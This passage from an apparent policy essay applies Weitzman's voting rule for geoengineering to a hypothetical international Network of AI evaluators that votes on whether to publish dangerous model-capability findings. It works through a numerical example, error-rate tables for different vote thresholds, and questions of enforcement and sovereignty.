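To find the best level for everyone, suppose that the current level is y and that a fraction F(y) of the world's people want no more than that. Raising it slightly harms those people at a rate of λ and benefits the rest at a rate of 1 − λ. The total harm therefore changes at a rate of

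λ × F(y) − (1 − λ) × [1 − F(y)] = F(y) − (1 − λ)

While this expression is negative, more geoengineering reduces the total harm. The expression reaches zero when F(y) = 1 − λ, that is, when a fraction λ of people want at least the current level.

Voting can reach that level without anyone calculating it. Raising the level requires a fraction λ of the votes, and lowering it requires a fraction 1 − λ. Weitzman suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, treating too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little. An increase would then need three quarters of the votes (λ = 3/4) and a decrease one quarter.

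In a hypothetical group of ten countries with equal populations, each wants a different whole number of units, from 1 to 10. If they act freely, the level is 10. If every increase needs unanimous consent, the level stays at 1. Under Weitzman's rule, the level settles at 3, because eight of the ten support going from 2 to 3, which is enough, but only seven support going from 3 to 4. Counting one citizen per country, the total harm is 9.25 under Weitzman's rule, compared with 11.25 under unanimity and 33.75 under free action.

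Weitzman would give the decisions to a body like a general assembly, perhaps with votes in proportion to population. An executive would carry them out and penalise countries that disobeyed, and a court would settle disputes. He acknowledges that the result depends on very strong assumptions, especially that everyone suffers from errors at the same rates, and that binding international votes have few precedents.

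### What the vote would need for capability findings

Evaluators in the model of the curse want the same thing and disagree because they make mistakes, whereas Weitzman's countries disagree because they want different things. The best majority to require is therefore different. The table applies four rules to ten members with independent errors.

| Votes needed to publish | Harmful finding (V* = −1) published | Beneficial finding (V* = +1) withheld |
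|---|---|---|
| One | 82% | Almost never |
| Six | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Eight (three quarters, rounded up) | About 1 in 75,000 | 20% |
| Ten | Almost never | 82% |

If harmful and beneficial findings are equally common, requiring eight votes is better than requiring six only if wrongly publishing a harmful finding is at least 100 times as bad as wrongly withholding a beneficial one. That could be true of prompts that get a model to help people make a pathogen, if nobody can withdraw the model, but it is unlikely to be true of a safety score. The Network would probably want a simple majority for most findings and a higher bar for a short list of dangerous ones. National rivalry would strengthen the case for a higher bar, because members would disagree about aims as well as facts.

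The vote to lower the level would have no use here, because members of the Network could not withdraw a finding once it was published. A country that regretted geoengineering could stop and wait for the effects to fade. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the planet by about 0.5 °C, but temperatures recovered within a couple of years.

Members would also need to know about a finding to vote on it, and telling all ten would increase the risk of a leak. They could avoid this by voting in advance on types of finding, such as elicitation methods for biological tasks on open-weight models. Weitzman would similarly prefer to fix λ early, ideally at a constitutional convention held well before geoengineering became a real threat, when countries might not yet know which side of a dispute they would be on.

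Votes in proportion to population would need some adjustment, because France and the European Union are both members of the Network and French citizens would be counted twice. Chinese citizens would not be counted unless China joined.

Enforcement is the largest gap. Only states are likely to attempt geoengineering, so an assembly of states could know whom to penalise. But a private person can publish a finding about an open-weight model. Only a national government could punish that person, so member countries would have to write the Network's decisions into their own laws. Doing so would remove the differences between national rules that let the most permissive member decide whether a finding is published, but only among countries that joined.

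Weitzman admits that he has no good answer to why a country would accept such limits on its sovereignty. He thinks a free-driver problem may be slightly easier to solve than a free-rider problem, because countries don't first have to agree on who pays. Countries that agreed to withhold findings would also have no large bill to split. The Network could give each member the others' confidential findings and deny them to any country that broke the rules, an incentive that a geoengineering assembly could not offer. This would appeal least to the United States and Britain, whose institutes already have the best access to leading developers and would probably learn the least from the other eight.
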